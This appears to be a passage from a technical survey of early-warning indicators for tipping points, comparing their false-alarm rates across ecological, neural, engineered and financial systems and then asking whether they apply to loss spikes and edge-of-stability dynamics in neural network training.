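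*Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (2026) tests its method, TIPMOC, on 100 simulated runs in which variance rises linearly with no bifurcation ahead. TIPMOC flagged none of them, although Kendall's tau was about as large as in systems approaching a bifurcation. Kendall's tau is a trend statistic that registers any steady increase, so it cannot distinguish the two cases.

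### What stricter thresholds buy

A common rule for triggering an alarm is based on standard deviations. The observer standardises each indicator by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, both calculated from the data so far, then adds several standardised indicators together. The alarm goes off when the sum exceeds its running average by one or two standard deviations (one or two sigma).

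Clements and Ozgul (2016), in *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse*, tested this rule on a single-celled predator living in small tubes. They fed some populations 300 prey a day throughout and reduced the others' supply to zero over 10, 15 or 20 days. They counted the predators daily, measured their body size, and tried all 127 combinations of seven indicators.

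With a one-sigma threshold, warnings came as early as 16 days before the populations began their final decline, but more than half of the well-fed populations also set off the alarm. A two-sigma threshold cut the false-alarm rate to about 10%, with detection rates of up to 65%. The best combinations still gave around ten days' notice, or about 20 generations.

These figures come from very few populations. Only ten well-fed populations remained after exclusions, so a single alarm changes the false-alarm rate by ten percentage points. Choosing the best of 127 combinations on the same data also makes the result look better than it is. The best combination included the average and spread of body size, which do not come from the theory of critical slowing down. Clements and Ozgul included them because starving predators shrink, so part of the improvement came from knowing the system.

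Another way to reduce false alarms is to wait for a second signal. Clements, McCarthy and Blanchard (2019), in *Early warning signals of recovery in complex systems*, simulated North Sea cod after decades of overfishing. In theory, systems slow down before a recovery as well as a collapse, so they looked for signals before the stock recovered. The cod recovered in 1,500 simulations where fishing declined to zero, but not in 300 where it continued.

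In simulations where fishing declined most slowly, a single two-sigma signal preceded 86% of recoveries and appeared in 13% of the simulations without a recovery. Requiring signals in two consecutive years lowered false alarms to 7% and still gave up to 83% detection, but the warnings came later. The method performed well with more than 20 years of earlier data and poorly with little. The simulated data were also much cleaner than those from a real fish survey.

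Both studies compare a system under changing conditions with one under constant conditions. Every simulated stock recovered once fishing declined, so the simulations included no case in which conditions changed and the stock stayed low. The false-alarm rates therefore measure only how often the alarm goes off under constant conditions. Someone watching a spike can already see a change, and needs to know how often the alarm goes off during rises that stop by themselves.

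Mullett (2026), in *Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control*, fixed the acceptable false-alarm rate in advance, at 3% to 7%. He applied standard indicators to two systems with feedback: financial markets around two crashes, and a simulated film recommender built on ratings from 40,339 users. No setting of any indicator had a false-alarm rate in that range. On the recommender, the closest of 105 settings had a false-alarm rate of 1.4% and detected 11% of events. On the markets, the closest setting for autocorrelation gave an alarm in 5 of 38 calm periods and only 1 of 16 periods before a crash.

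This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because with 38 calm periods only a setting with exactly two false alarms could qualify, and a finer search might have found an acceptable setting for the recommender. Mullett's own detector, which was designed for such loops, never went off.

### How many alarms are real

How often an alarm is right also depends on how common real events are, as the example of 50 runaways among 1,000 spikes showed. If p is the share of cases with a real event, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

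dp / (dp + f(1 − p)).

The two-sigma results were a 65% detection rate and a 10% false-alarm rate. If 1% of cases are real, then 100 of every 10,000 cases are real, and 65 of those raise an alarm. The other 9,900 cases raise 990 false alarms, so 65 of the 1,055 alarms, or about 6%, are real. The table applies the same calculation to the other results.

| Alarm | Detection | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real, if 1% of cases are |
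|---|---|---|---|
| Variance trend, simulated population | 90% | 49% | 1.8% |
| Model-based test, water fleas | 90% | 35% | 2.5% |
| Two-sigma threshold, predators | 65% | 10% | 6.2% |
| One signal, cod | 86% | 13% | 6.3% |
| Two consecutive signals, cod | 83% | 7% | 10.7% |

An alarm that is right 6% of the time can still be useful, because it raises the estimated risk from 1% to 6%. That may justify a quick check, such as reading a sample of a model's outputs, but probably not abandoning an expensive training run. If there is no alarm, the estimated risk falls only from 1% to about 0.4%. For half the alarms to be real at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.7%.

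### The cost of checking repeatedly

Monitoring repeats the same test, and each repeat is another chance for a false alarm. If a test has a 5% false-alarm rate and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40% after ten checks and 92% after fifty. Real checks share most of their data, so the chance grows more slowly. Clements and Ozgul point out that even a stable system will eventually cross a two-sigma threshold, which makes a fixed threshold unworkable for long records.

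A correction for repeated checking has to limit the chance of a false alarm across all the checks together. *Sequential Structure-Sensitive Residual Diagnostics for PDE Inverse Problems* (2026) compares two attempts at this on 200 simulated runs in which nothing was wrong. One rule divides the permitted 5% false-alarm rate by the number of the check, allowing 5% at the first, 2.5% at the second, 1.7% at the third, and so on. The total of these allowances exceeds 10% after four checks and continues to grow. The rule gave false alarms in 8.5% of runs.

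The other test keeps a running score of the evidence and raises an alarm only when the score passes 20 (1/0.05). It is designed so that, when nothing is wrong, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever passing 20, however often someone checks it. It gave a false alarm in one of 200 runs.

### Testing for growth that is already explosive

Economists have developed tests for whether a series has already crossed a threshold, mainly to detect bubbles in asset prices. Phillips, Shi and Yu (2013), in *Testing for Multiple Bubbles 1*, describe the version that many later studies use. It starts from the equation

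y_t = μ + ρy_{t−1} + ε_t,

where y_t is the current value, μ a constant and ε_t a random shock. In a simple loop measured once per trip, ρ is the loop gain, and economists call a series with ρ above one explosive. If ρ equals one, the series is a random walk, in which shocks neither grow nor fade.

The test estimates ρ, subtracts one and divides by the standard error, so a large value is evidence of explosive growth. Because a bubble may occupy only a small part of the record, Phillips and colleagues repeat the calculation for every stretch above a minimum length and keep the largest result. They raise the threshold for significance to allow for this searching. With a minimum stretch of 40 observations, the result must exceed 1.48 to be significant at the 5% level in a record of 100 observations, and 2.21 in a record of 400.

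They date the start of a bubble to the first moment when the statistic, computed from data up to then, exceeds its critical value, and the end to when it falls back below that value. They also require a minimum duration to exclude short blips.

In 5,000 simulated random walks per setting, the test gave false alarms in 4.4% to 5.9% of cases, close to the intended 5%. It detected 56% of simulated bubbles with 100 observations, 83% with 200 and 98% with 400. In another set of simulations, each series had 100 observations and contained one bubble, during which it grew by about 6% per step. The dating method found a bubble in 81% of these series when the growth lasted 10 steps and in 96% when it lasted 20. It also tended to overcount, finding an average of about 1.2 bubbles in the series where it found any.

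The equation often includes a few earlier changes in the series to absorb short-term patterns, and the low false-alarm rate depends on how their number is chosen. When Phillips and colleagues used a common statistical procedure to choose the number, the false-alarm rate rose to 38% with 100 observations and 79% with 400. When they fixed it at three, the rate stayed below 4%.

*Testing for explosive bubbles* (Skrobotov, 2022) reviews evidence that the test also often finds nonexistent bubbles when volatility shifts or trends over time, when shocks have a long memory, or when the average growth rate changes abruptly. A common correction for volatility multiplies each observed change by a random number with mean zero, then uses the running total of the products as an artificial series. This keeps the calm and turbulent periods in place but removes any systematic growth. Repeating it many times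 shows how large the test statistic becomes without a bubble. *Understanding the explosive trend in EU ETS prices* (2019), a study of carbon permits, notes that a similar correction for correlated shocks returns the false-alarm rate to its intended level but makes the test less likely to detect real bubbles.

Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, developed a test that tolerates changing volatility and applied it to companies exposed to the AI boom. For 2022 to 2026, an older test labelled 11 of 12 stocks explosive, while the new test labelled six. For 2018 to 2020, the older test labelled ten of 11 stocks explosive and the new test labelled one. Nobody knows which of these stocks were truly in a bubble, so these counts don't give an error rate, but a test that flags nearly every stock is of little use. In simulations, where the answer was known, the new test found the start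 of a bubble in 82.5% of cases with constant volatility and 65.9% with strongly varying volatility, compared with 76.2% and 62.4% for the older test.

A current spike provides only a short stretch of growth at the end of the record. Skrobotov describes a method by Astill and colleagues that measures whether about the last ten changes are getting steadily larger. It then compares the result with the same measurement on earlier stretches of the record, which serve as the negative control. In simulations by Astill and colleagues, the method detected short bubbles at the end of a record better than the test by Phillips and colleagues.

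Tests for explosive growth use the climb itself instead of removing it, but they measure only its gain so far, which is not enough to tell a passing spike from a runaway. In the first set of simulations by Phillips and colleagues, a bubble that passes a certain size grows faster but has a 15% chance of collapsing at every step, so it lasts fewer than seven more steps on average. The test correctly classified these series as explosive, even though every bubble would eventually burst on its own.

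## Results from lakes, beehives, brains and drones

In a lake or a brain, nobody knows beforehand whether a threshold lies ahead, and an indicator can fail for several reasons. Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) separate three requirements for a warning signal in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*. A signal is plausible if the system can undergo a transition that critical slowing down should precede. It is detectable if the available measurements cover a long enough period and are frequent and clean enough to show it. It is predictive if it distinguishes systems that will collapse from those that won't, early enough for someone to act. A plausible and detectable signal may still not be predictive, because the same trend can appear in systems that survive.

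### Abrupt changes without a fold

A clear lake turning murky is a standard example of a tipping point, so lakes should be a good place to look for warnings. In *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) collected plankton records from nine lakes and first checked which lakes had gone through a critical transition, meaning a jump between stable states at a fold. To qualify, the plankton had to change abruptly over time and also jump in response to a small change in conditions, measured with an index of water temperature, nitrate and phosphorus. Plankton densities also had to cluster around two levels and show hysteresis, where the same conditions go with different plankton levels before and after the jump.

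They judged plant and animal plankton separately, which gave 18 cases. Only four qualified, each in a different lake: the plant plankton of Lake Kinneret and Lake Washington, and the animal plankton of Lake Kasumigaura and Lake Monona. Lake Mendota, where earlier researchers had reported a lasting shift, qualified for neither group. Many of the abrupt changes that ecologists want to predict may therefore be of a kind that can happen without any prior slowing down.

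O'Brien and colleagues then cut each record off before the transition and tested the indicators on what remained. They had 44 series that led to a critical transition and 242 that did not, covering 9 to 30 years (median 17). For each method, they tried different ways of removing trends and seasons and kept the combination that gave the most correct predictions in the lakes with transitions, which gave the indicators an advantage.

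Even so, the results were poor. The best method combined several species and used an expanding window, which starts at the beginning of the record and grows with each new measurement. O'Brien and colleagues estimated that it classified 59% of cases correctly with monthly data and 71% with yearly data. Expanding windows on single species reached 57% and 67%. The usual sliding window on single species got only 29% right with yearly data. The 95% intervals for all of these estimates included 50%, the result of guessing.

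EWSNet, a machine-learning model trained to recognise approaching transitions, was right about 41% of the time. Its two versions, one trained on rescaled data and the other on data that had not been rescaled, made very different kinds of errors. The table compares both with the most consistent of the other indicators, which combines the species into the single series with the strongest autocorrelation.

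| Method | Detection, monthly | False alarms, monthly | Detection, yearly | False alarms, yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWSNet, unscaled | 92% | 80% | 88% | 94% |
| EWSNet, scaled | 12% | 23% | 8% | 3% |
| Combined autocorrelation | 62% | 51% | 70% | 48% |

Both versions of EWSNet perform close to chance, since their detection rates are near their false-alarm rates. Rescaling the data mainly changed how often the model raised an alarm, rather than how well it distinguished lakes with a transition from those without. A detection rate of 92% would look impressive without the 242 comparison series. The combined indicator does a little better, but with yearly data its alarm is only about one and a half times as likely before a transition as without one.

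There are two reasons to interpret these failures cautiously. O'Brien and colleagues call their classification of the lakes a "best guess", because nobody can confirm a fold from observations alone. They also didn't adjust EWSNet to each lake before applying it, as its developers recommend doing. But adjusting it requires realistic training data for that particular lake, and anyone who can produce such data already has a model of the lake that may be more useful than the indicator.

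The opposite error is a signal without any threshold behind it. Among the critical studies that Wilkat, Rings and Lehnertz (2019), in *No evidence for critical slowing down prior to human epileptic seizures*, cite is one from 2015 by Wagner and Eisenman, who reported that early-warning signals "falsely predict abrupt sea ice loss". Heat storage shows one way in which this could happen. Suppose the surface temperature T returns to its normal value according to

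C dT/dt = −λT,

where C is the heat needed to warm the surface layer by one degree and λ is the strength of the restoring feedback. The recovery time is C/λ. Open water stores more heat than thin ice, so C grows as the ice retreats, and recovery slows down even if λ stays the same. If C doubles, an autocorrelation of 0.61 rises to 0.78, with no loss of stability. Random heat flows of constant strength would meanwhile produce half the variance in temperature, because the same amount of heat warms the layer less. An analyst who relied on autocorrelation alone would raise a false alarm, while one who required both indicators to rise would not.

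### Beehives: from a plausible signal to a useless one

Honeybee colonies can collapse within a year or two of an infestation with *Varroa* mites. Proverbio and colleagues tested all three requirements on these colonies, starting with whether a signal is plausible. Their simplest model divides a colony into hive workers and foragers. As the foragers' death rate rises, the stable colony size shrinks until it reaches zero at a critical rate. The other two models add food stores and extra deaths among young bees, and behave the same way. In all three, the healthy state merges with extinction, rather than vanishing while the colony is still large, as it would at a fold. The colony's recovery from disturbances should still slow down first.

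To test whether anyone could detect it, they simulated the first model at ten death rates, each closer than the last to the critical rate, and computed variance and autocorrelation at each. With one year of data per death rate, neither indicator showed a lasting significant trend, whether they sampled the colony every 0.1 days or every 200. With longer records, trends became significant after about 1,600 days, provided the samples were less than 100 days apart.

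This test was easier than monitoring a real colony, because each death rate had its own record. Ten one-year records add up to ten years of data, and ten 1,600-day records add up to almost 44 years, whereas a beekeeper has one colony whose condition changes within months.

The real data came from ten hives in northern Italy in 2018. Researchers treated five against mites and left the other five, at a site 4 km away, to become infested. Four of the infested colonies collapsed, and the other six colonies survived. A sensor in each hive recorded the temperature every 20 minutes from August to November. Bees keep a healthy hive near 35°C in summer, so a falling temperature may mean that the colony is weakening. Variance and autocorrelation often rose in the infested hives, as the theory predicts, but judging by the AUC values, these rises were little help in identifying the colonies that would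 collapse.

| Indicator | AUC, daily averages | AUC, 20-minute data |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Lag-1 autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Mean temperature did best in both data sets. That makes sense if the models are right, because the colony shrinks on the way to collapse, so its decline doesn't have to be inferred from fluctuations. But when an AUC compares only four hives with six, chance alone typically moves it about 0.2 away from 0.5. None of these values is clearly different from guessing, and mean temperature's lead over the other indicators could easily be luck. Proverbio and colleagues treat the values as descriptive.

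For mean temperature, Proverbio and colleagues chose the alarm level that best balanced detection against false alarms, and they required the signal to last five days. With daily averages, the alarm went off in all six surviving hives but in only two of the four that collapsed. With the 20-minute data, it went off in all ten. Every hive cools in autumn, so a falling temperature is not specific to dying colonies.

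Temperature was also a poor substitute for colony size. In some hives it stayed steady while the number of bees dropped, and in others it fell while the number held steady or grew. The temperature fluctuations were already strongly autocorrelated, which can hide a further rise in autocorrelation. Since all the untreated hives stood at one site and all the treated ones at another, even a high AUC could have reflected the mites or the site rather than a coming collapse.

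### Brains that speed up before a seizure

An epileptic seizure starts abruptly and usually stops by itself, so it is a close biological counterpart of a self-limiting spike. Several earlier papers had claimed to find critical slowing down around seizures, although at least one of them, by Kramer and colleagues in 2012, concerned how seizures end. Other studies had found none. Wilkat and colleagues suspected that the results conflicted because of selective data or the large natural variation in brain activity, so they analysed long recordings that included the many hours without seizures.

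They used 2,056 hours of recordings from electrodes inside the brains of 28 patients, covering about 1,650 sites and 105 seizures. For each site, they computed variance and autocorrelation in windows of about 20 seconds. They compared the four hours before each seizure with the rest of the recording, leaving out the hour after each seizure began. To test whether a difference could be due to chance, they shuffled the intervals between seizures 19 times and repeated the comparison with each set of false seizure times. A site passed only if the real times gave a larger difference than all 19 false sets.

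About one site in seven passed, and at most of these the indicators pointed to faster recovery before a seizure, not slower. On average, the differences were only 7% larger than the largest one found with the false seizure times. After Wilkat and colleagues checked where the electrodes were, two or three patients still showed slowing before seizures, at 1–2% of their sites. Results were similar for shorter periods before the seizure.

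Both indicators also followed a strong daily rhythm, probably linked to sleep and waking, which is a likely source of false alarms. Someone who looked only at the hours before a morning seizure could easily mistake part of this rhythm for a warning.

Speeding up could itself be a warning sign. Besides the narrowing bowl, Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes describe a second mechanism, in which systems that stick and then suddenly slip respond faster to noise before they slip. An experiment has reproduced it. But an observer would still need a model of the brain to know whether to expect speeding up or slowing down.

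The seizure result isn't conclusive. In 2020, Maturana and colleagues proposed slowing down as a marker of how susceptible a patient is to seizures. Tracking a slowly changing risk is a different task from detecting a warning in the last four hours before a seizure, and the daily rhythm would complicate both. Wilkat and colleagues suggest that it may be too simple to picture the epileptic brain as gradually approaching a bifurcation.

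### Drones losing stability

Engineers have had much better results with drones. A drone's flight controller runs a fast feedback loop. It measures the drone's motion, changes the speed of the four rotors, and measures again. Corrections that come too late or are too strong amplify the error they were meant to remove.

van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Early warning signals for loss of control*, weakened such a loop on purpose by cutting the tips off propeller blades. Their autonomous drone could not fly stably with 30% damage to one propeller, and it sometimes lost control at 15% in demanding conditions. They made 247 flights of about a minute each, with 0%, 10% or 15% damage, some hovering and some following a path, with and without wind. For each rotor, they computed the autocorrelation of its speed in windows of 0.6 seconds.

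Autocorrelation rose with damage. The probability that a measurement from a damaged drone was higher than one from an undamaged drone (the AUC) was 0.59 at 10% damage and 0.76 at 15%. Autocorrelation was also sensitive to unintended weaknesses. It rose more when the rear rotors were damaged than when the front ones were, probably because the battery sits towards the back and makes the rear rotors work harder.

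In a second experiment, van Beers and colleagues used a similar drone with different flight software. It relied less on the sensors that damaged blades disturb, and it could hover with up to 55% damage. Its autocorrelation also rose, but at higher levels of damage. This supports the view that the indicator responds to the stability of the whole loop, not just to the state of the propeller.

The extra shaking of a damaged blade could also explain the rise in autocorrelation, since changed disturbances can raise it by themselves. In *Indicators of resilience for autonomous control systems*, van Beers, Kim and colleagues (2026) simulated a drone that loses thrust in one rotor without any extra vibration. Autocorrelation still rose as thrust fell, even while the drone hovered without trouble, which is some evidence against the vibration explanation.

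They also simulated a pole balancing upright on a moving cart and varied the strength of the force that tips it over. Raising this force from half to twice its normal strength made the pole less stable without increasing its average error, but the median autocorrelation of the controller's actions rose from 0.73 to 0.79. It reached 0.83 at 2.5 times the normal strength, and at three times the normal strength, the pole fell in 98% of runs.

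The results from real flights were less clear. With a thrust loss of about 14.5%, a drone looked the same as a healthy one when hovering and differed only when flying figures of eight. With a loss of 21.5%, three of five figure-of-eight flights crashed, and in the other two the drone repeatedly shot upwards out of control. There were only five flights per condition, so small differences could have gone unnoticed. Still, the result suggests that a system that seems stable during easy work may be close to instability during harder work.

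These experiments show that the signal is plausible and detectable, but not that it predicts a particular crash. Van Beers and colleagues compared groups of flights that all ended without a crash. They also needed flights by an undamaged drone for comparison, and they could not tell from the indicator how far away the threshold was.

### Lead times and false alarms in fast machines

van Beers, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down for predicting controller induced loss of control in quadrotors*, tested prediction itself. They used 91 events in which four different drones really lost control. Most came from a manoeuvre in which the drone spins at 2,000 degrees per second. Because the motors respond with a delay, the drone begins to rock, and the rocking grows until it crashes. They defined loss of control as the moment when the drone tilts by more than 90 degrees. On two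 of the drones, the events were sudden climbs that the pilot or autopilot could not stop.

Autocorrelation alone gave too many false alarms, so Van Beers and colleagues compared its recent values with two reference distributions, one from normal flights and one for loss of control, and computed which they resembled more. They ran this comparison over several window lengths at once. The shortest window reacts first, and the delay before the next one reacts helps to estimate how much time is left before loss of control.

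| Drone | Losses of control | Correctly detected | Normal flights | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataCan75 | 49 | 48 | 6 | 1 |
| CineGo | 34 | 34 | 11 | 2 |
| DamselFly | 4 | 4 | 13 | 1 |
| SuperKnight5 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

In total, the method detected 90 of the 91 events and gave false alarms in 5 of 31 normal flights, or 16%. In the remaining event, the alarm went off before the dangerous manoeuvre began. With so few normal flights, the true false-alarm rate could be between about 7% and 33%. If the rate is 16% and one flight in a hundred loses control, only about 6% of alarms would be correct. That could be acceptable for a drone, which can respond to an alarm by flying more gently for a moment.

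Lead times were short, averaging about 0.44 seconds on the DataCan75 and reaching 0.9 seconds at most. But the DataCan75's controller updates 4,000 times a second, so 0.44 seconds is enough for about 1,800 corrections. The timing forecasts were less accurate for the uncontrolled climbs, with an average error of about three seconds on the SuperKnight5.

These results are more relevant than most to judging a spike, because the rocking had usually begun when the alarm went off. On the CineGo, the alarm came on average before the tilt exceeded 40 degrees, while normal flights by the same drone often went beyond 70 degrees. A simple limit on the angle would have confused harmless manoeuvres with the start of a crash, but the autocorrelation of the rotor speeds mostly separated them.

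van Beers and colleagues also found that they hardly needed examples of failure. When they replaced the measured distribution for loss of control with the assumption that autocorrelation would lie between 0.9 and 1, the method detected the same events on the CineGo, only slightly later. They did need normal flights by each drone. They had chosen the method's settings by trying many combinations, which may flatter the results on the first two drones, but the other two used mostly the CineGo's settings.

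In another test, Pavithran and Sujith (2021), in *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals*, heated a wire mesh inside a metre-long tube with air flowing through it. Sound waves change how much heat the mesh gives off, and the changing heat strengthens the sound. The same kind of feedback can damage rocket engines and gas turbines. When the researchers raised the heating in small steps, the tube stayed quiet up to about 600 watts and then suddenly became loud.

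They then increased the voltage steadily at different rates. Autocorrelation rose well before the loud oscillations, whereas variance rose only when they began. While the tube was quiet, the measured pressure changes were mostly random noise, with almost no correlation between successive measurements. Nearer the threshold, faint bursts of regular oscillation appeared, too weak to add much to the variance but regular enough to raise the autocorrelation. The advantage of one indicator over the other therefore depends on how much unrelated noise the sensor picks up.

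The warning time shrank as the heating sped up. It was roughly proportional to r^(−0.76), where r is the rate at which the voltage rose, so doubling the rate cut the warning time by about 41% and a tenfold increase cut it by about 83%. Faster heating also delayed the loud oscillations, so the tube could be well past 600 watts before they began. At one of the higher rates, they started about 470 watts beyond the threshold.

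Pavithran and Sujith saw no false warnings, but they checked for them only in runs with constant heating far below the threshold, such as one at 254 watts. Their study, like the predator and cod studies, has no negative control in which conditions change, such as a run where the heating rises but stops just short of 600 watts.

### Why machines gave clearer warnings than lakes

The amount of data varies widely between these systems, but it cannot alone explain the results. A one-minute drone flight at 500 measurements a second gives 30,000 values, while 17 years of monthly lake samples give 204. Yet the indicators failed on both the beehives, which were measured 72 times a day, and the brain recordings, which had 200 measurements a second for more than 2,000 hours. A long record doesn't help if the system never slowly approaches a threshold, because the record then contains no signal to find.

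In the drone and heated-tube experiments, the researchers caused the loss of stability themselves. They knew it was coming and what was driving it, and they could start again from a healthy state as often as they liked. Lake managers see a particular shift only once, while nutrients, temperature and species all change together. Knowing the cause in advance also makes the machine experiments easier tests of the indicators, because the researchers mostly don't have to determine whether a threshold exists.

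Engineers could also take measurements inside the drone's control loop. The controller sets the rotor speed, which then moves the drone, so any instability in the loop has to affect rotor speed. By contrast, hive temperature is only loosely connected to the number of bees, and a single kind of plankton may hardly respond to the process destabilising its lake.

Researchers can measure recovery directly in some machines instead of inferring it from random fluctuations. In *Critical Slowing Down in a Real Physical System*, Marconi, Alfaro-Bittner and colleagues (2024) repeatedly disturbed a laser near the power at which it starts to emit light, and timed how long each resulting pulse lasted. They disturbed it by briefly changing how much light it lost internally. An earlier attempt had failed because it varied the power supply, which has no direct effect on the light while the laser is off.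 The responses to the new disturbance varied so much that they had to average many of them.

When Marconi and colleagues held the laser's power constant, the average response to brief disturbances was longest right at the threshold. Longer disturbances gave some advance warning, because the response grew as the power approached the threshold from below. When they raised the power continuously, the longest response came only after the laser had passed the threshold, and it came later the faster they raised the power. When they lowered the power, the response lengthened before the laser switched off.

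## Whether AI training meets the conditions the indicators assume

Training a neural network is more like flying a drone than managing a lake, because engineers build the feedback loop, log it at every step and can run it again. A network's behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. In each training step, the computer measures the network's error on some data (the loss) and calculates how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly (the gradient). It then moves every weight a small distance, set by the learning rate, in the direction that lowers the loss. The new weights determine the next gradient, which makes training a feedback loop.

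Training logs easily meet the requirement for a long, complete and evenly sampled record. The other conditions are harder to meet, as the learning rate illustrates.

### What the learning rate does to the indicators

Consider a single weight at a distance x from its best value, on a loss curve with the shape ½hx². The steepness h (strictly, the curvature) says how fast the gradient grows with distance. With learning rate r, a step replaces x with x − rhx, so each step multiplies the distance by

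1 − rh.

The distance shrinks only while rh is between 0 and 2, so for a given learning rate r, the steepness h must stay below 2/r. The multiplier is the signed loop gain. When it is negative, each step overshoots the best value, and if the steepness is above 2/r, each overshoot is larger than the last.

Training is noisy because the computer usually estimates the gradient from a small batch of data. If the noise in the gradient has standard deviation s, the variance of x settles at r²s²/(1 − (1 − rh)²), and the lag-1 autocorrelation equals the multiplier, 1 − rh.

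| Learning rate r | Steepness h | Autocorrelation | Variance (first row = 1) | Share of the limit 2/r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.90 | 1 | 5% |
| 0.01 | 190 | −0.90 | 1 | 95% |
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.5% |

The first two rows have the same variance, although only the second is close to instability. As h rises from 10 to 190, the autocorrelation falls steadily, while the variance drops by 81% up to h = 100 and then climbs back. An analyst waiting for both indicators to rise would never raise an alarm. *Predicting discrete-time bifurcations with deep learning* (2023) reports falling autocorrelation and rising variance before a period-doubling bifurcation, which is the type of threshold in this example. A fall in autocorrelation can therefore serve as a warning, but only if the analyst knows which type of threshold lies ahead.

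The third row shows a false alarm. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth raises the limit from 200 to 2,000, which increases the margin of safety. But it also raises the autocorrelation to 0.99, which in a lake would suggest that collapse was close. Many training runs lower the learning rate as they go, so an ordinary schedule can produce the same false alarm.

Engineers also tend to log the loss rather than the position of a weight. The loss here is ½hx², so it doesn't depend on the sign of x. With normally distributed noise, the autocorrelation of the loss is the square of the multiplier, or 0.81 in both of the first two rows.

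### A moving state, changing noise and too many dimensions

A network in training has no resting state to fluctuate around. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, describes training as a noisy system whose data and schedule change. We can still ask whether a slightly shifted copy of the network would stay close to the original's path, which *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training* (2024) calls orbital stability.

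Some directions settle quickly. Recovery takes about 1/(rh) steps, where r is the learning rate and h is the direction's steepness. At a learning rate of 0.01, a direction with a steepness of 10 recovers in about ten steps, while one with a steepness of 0.001 needs about 100,000. Clarke and colleagues found that a system has to recover roughly ten times faster than its conditions change. Steep directions may recover fast enough between two changes of schedule, but very flat ones would not in most runs.

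The schedule changes can be abrupt. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open language models, the largest of which has 375 billion weights. After 210,000 of that model's 450,000 training steps, the developers switched to a new data mixture, discarded the training method's running averages, and raised the learning rate again from almost zero over 1,000 steps. The average loss was 0.88 at the end of the first phase and 1.10 over the first 100 steps of the second. Part of that jump reflects the different data, and any indicator computed over a sliding window that included the switch would mostly have reflected the switch itself.

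Gradient noise changes too. Its variance is inversely proportional to the number of examples in a batch, so quadrupling the batch cuts it to a quarter without changing the steepness. The noise also depends on the network's current weights, because gradients from different examples vary more at some weights than at others. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) treats the ratio of learning rate to batch size as a temperature that sets how often noise knocks a network out of a state. In its simplified model, the logarithm of the waiting time is proportional to batch size divided by learning rate. Doubling the batch size would then roughly square the waiting time, for example from 1,000 steps to a million. As with other noise-induced jumps, earlier fluctuations would not show when the jump would happen.

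It is also hard to know what to measure in a model with billions of weights. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen show that even in a system with just a position and a velocity, the two can behave differently. Near the threshold, the position's autocorrelation approaches 1, while the velocity's levels off, at about 0.37 if the friction is 1 and measurements are one time unit apart. Many training methods also have a velocity, called momentum, so a slowdown that would be visible in the weights might not be visible in a log of step sizes.

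### Living at the edge of stability

In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) used the whole training set at every step, which removes batch noise, and tracked the sharpness, meaning the curvature in the steepest direction. The sharpness tended to rise while it was below the limit 2/r, and it often reached that limit and stayed there.

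In one run, a small image classifier had a learning rate of 0.01, which set the limit on sharpness at 200. Once the sharpness passed 200, the weights began to swing in the steepest direction, a little further each time. At first the swings were too small to affect the loss, which kept falling smoothly. About 215 steps after the crossing, the loss spiked. It then began falling again, with many small rises, while the sharpness hovered at or just above the limit.

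Cohen and colleagues also cut the learning rate in the middle of a run, which raised the sharpness limit from 200 to 300. The sharpness immediately started climbing and stopped only near the new limit. Lowering the learning rate may therefore create only a temporary margin of safety. A small enough learning rate avoided the limit altogether, but in one comparison it lengthened training from 1,000 steps to 3,700.

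Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explain why the swings stop growing. Let x be the size of the swing in the steepest direction and y the amount by which the sharpness exceeds the limit. Their simplified equations for one step are

x → −(1 + ry)x
y → y + r(α − βx²/2).

Here α is the rate at which ordinary training raises the sharpness, and β measures how strongly large swings lower it.

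In the second equation, the sharpness rises while x is small. Once it passes the limit, the swings grow. At a learning rate of 0.01 and a sharpness of 202, the multiplier is −1.02 and the swings double in size about every 35 steps. Once x exceeds √(2α/β), the sharpness starts to fall, because the swings carry the network into a flatter region. The swings keep growing until the sharpness drops below the limit, then shrink, and the cycle starts again. After a change of variables, these are the predator-prey equations, in which predators multiply until they have eaten too many of their prey.

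This is a self-limiting spike with a known mechanism. The climb ends because of a term that is negligible while the swings are small, so someone who measured only the early growth would have no evidence of that term.

The equations assume a single unstable direction, but real training can have several. In a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, Farid found several curvatures 5% to 14% above the limit at the same time. Training did not diverge, and the curvature along the step the network took stayed at the limit. In ordinary training, which uses batches, *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) finds that a version of sharpness computed from individual batches settles at 2/r, while the sharpness for the whole data set stays below it. Not every run reaches the edge. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) finds that the sharpness rises only if it starts below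 the level at which it would stabilise and the learning rate leaves room for it to rise.

An alarm for closeness to a threshold would therefore be nearly useless in such runs. It would detect the threshold correctly but stay on almost permanently, even though training at the edge often succeeds. The threshold also differs from a fold. For simple two-layer linear networks, *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) shows that the oscillation appears continuously as the learning rate passes the limit, so crossing it doesn't by itself move the network to a distant state.

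### Spikes that end and losses that never recover

Large models usually train with Adam, which divides each weight's step by the square root of a running average of its recent squared gradients. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) traces some spikes to this average. When gradients become small, the average shrinks and the effective steps grow, until the curvature in the direction of the gradient exceeds the limit. In a small transformer, the periods when this curvature stayed above the limit matched all seven loss spikes. Averaging over a shorter period reduced the number of spikes, including in a larger model with 187 million weights.

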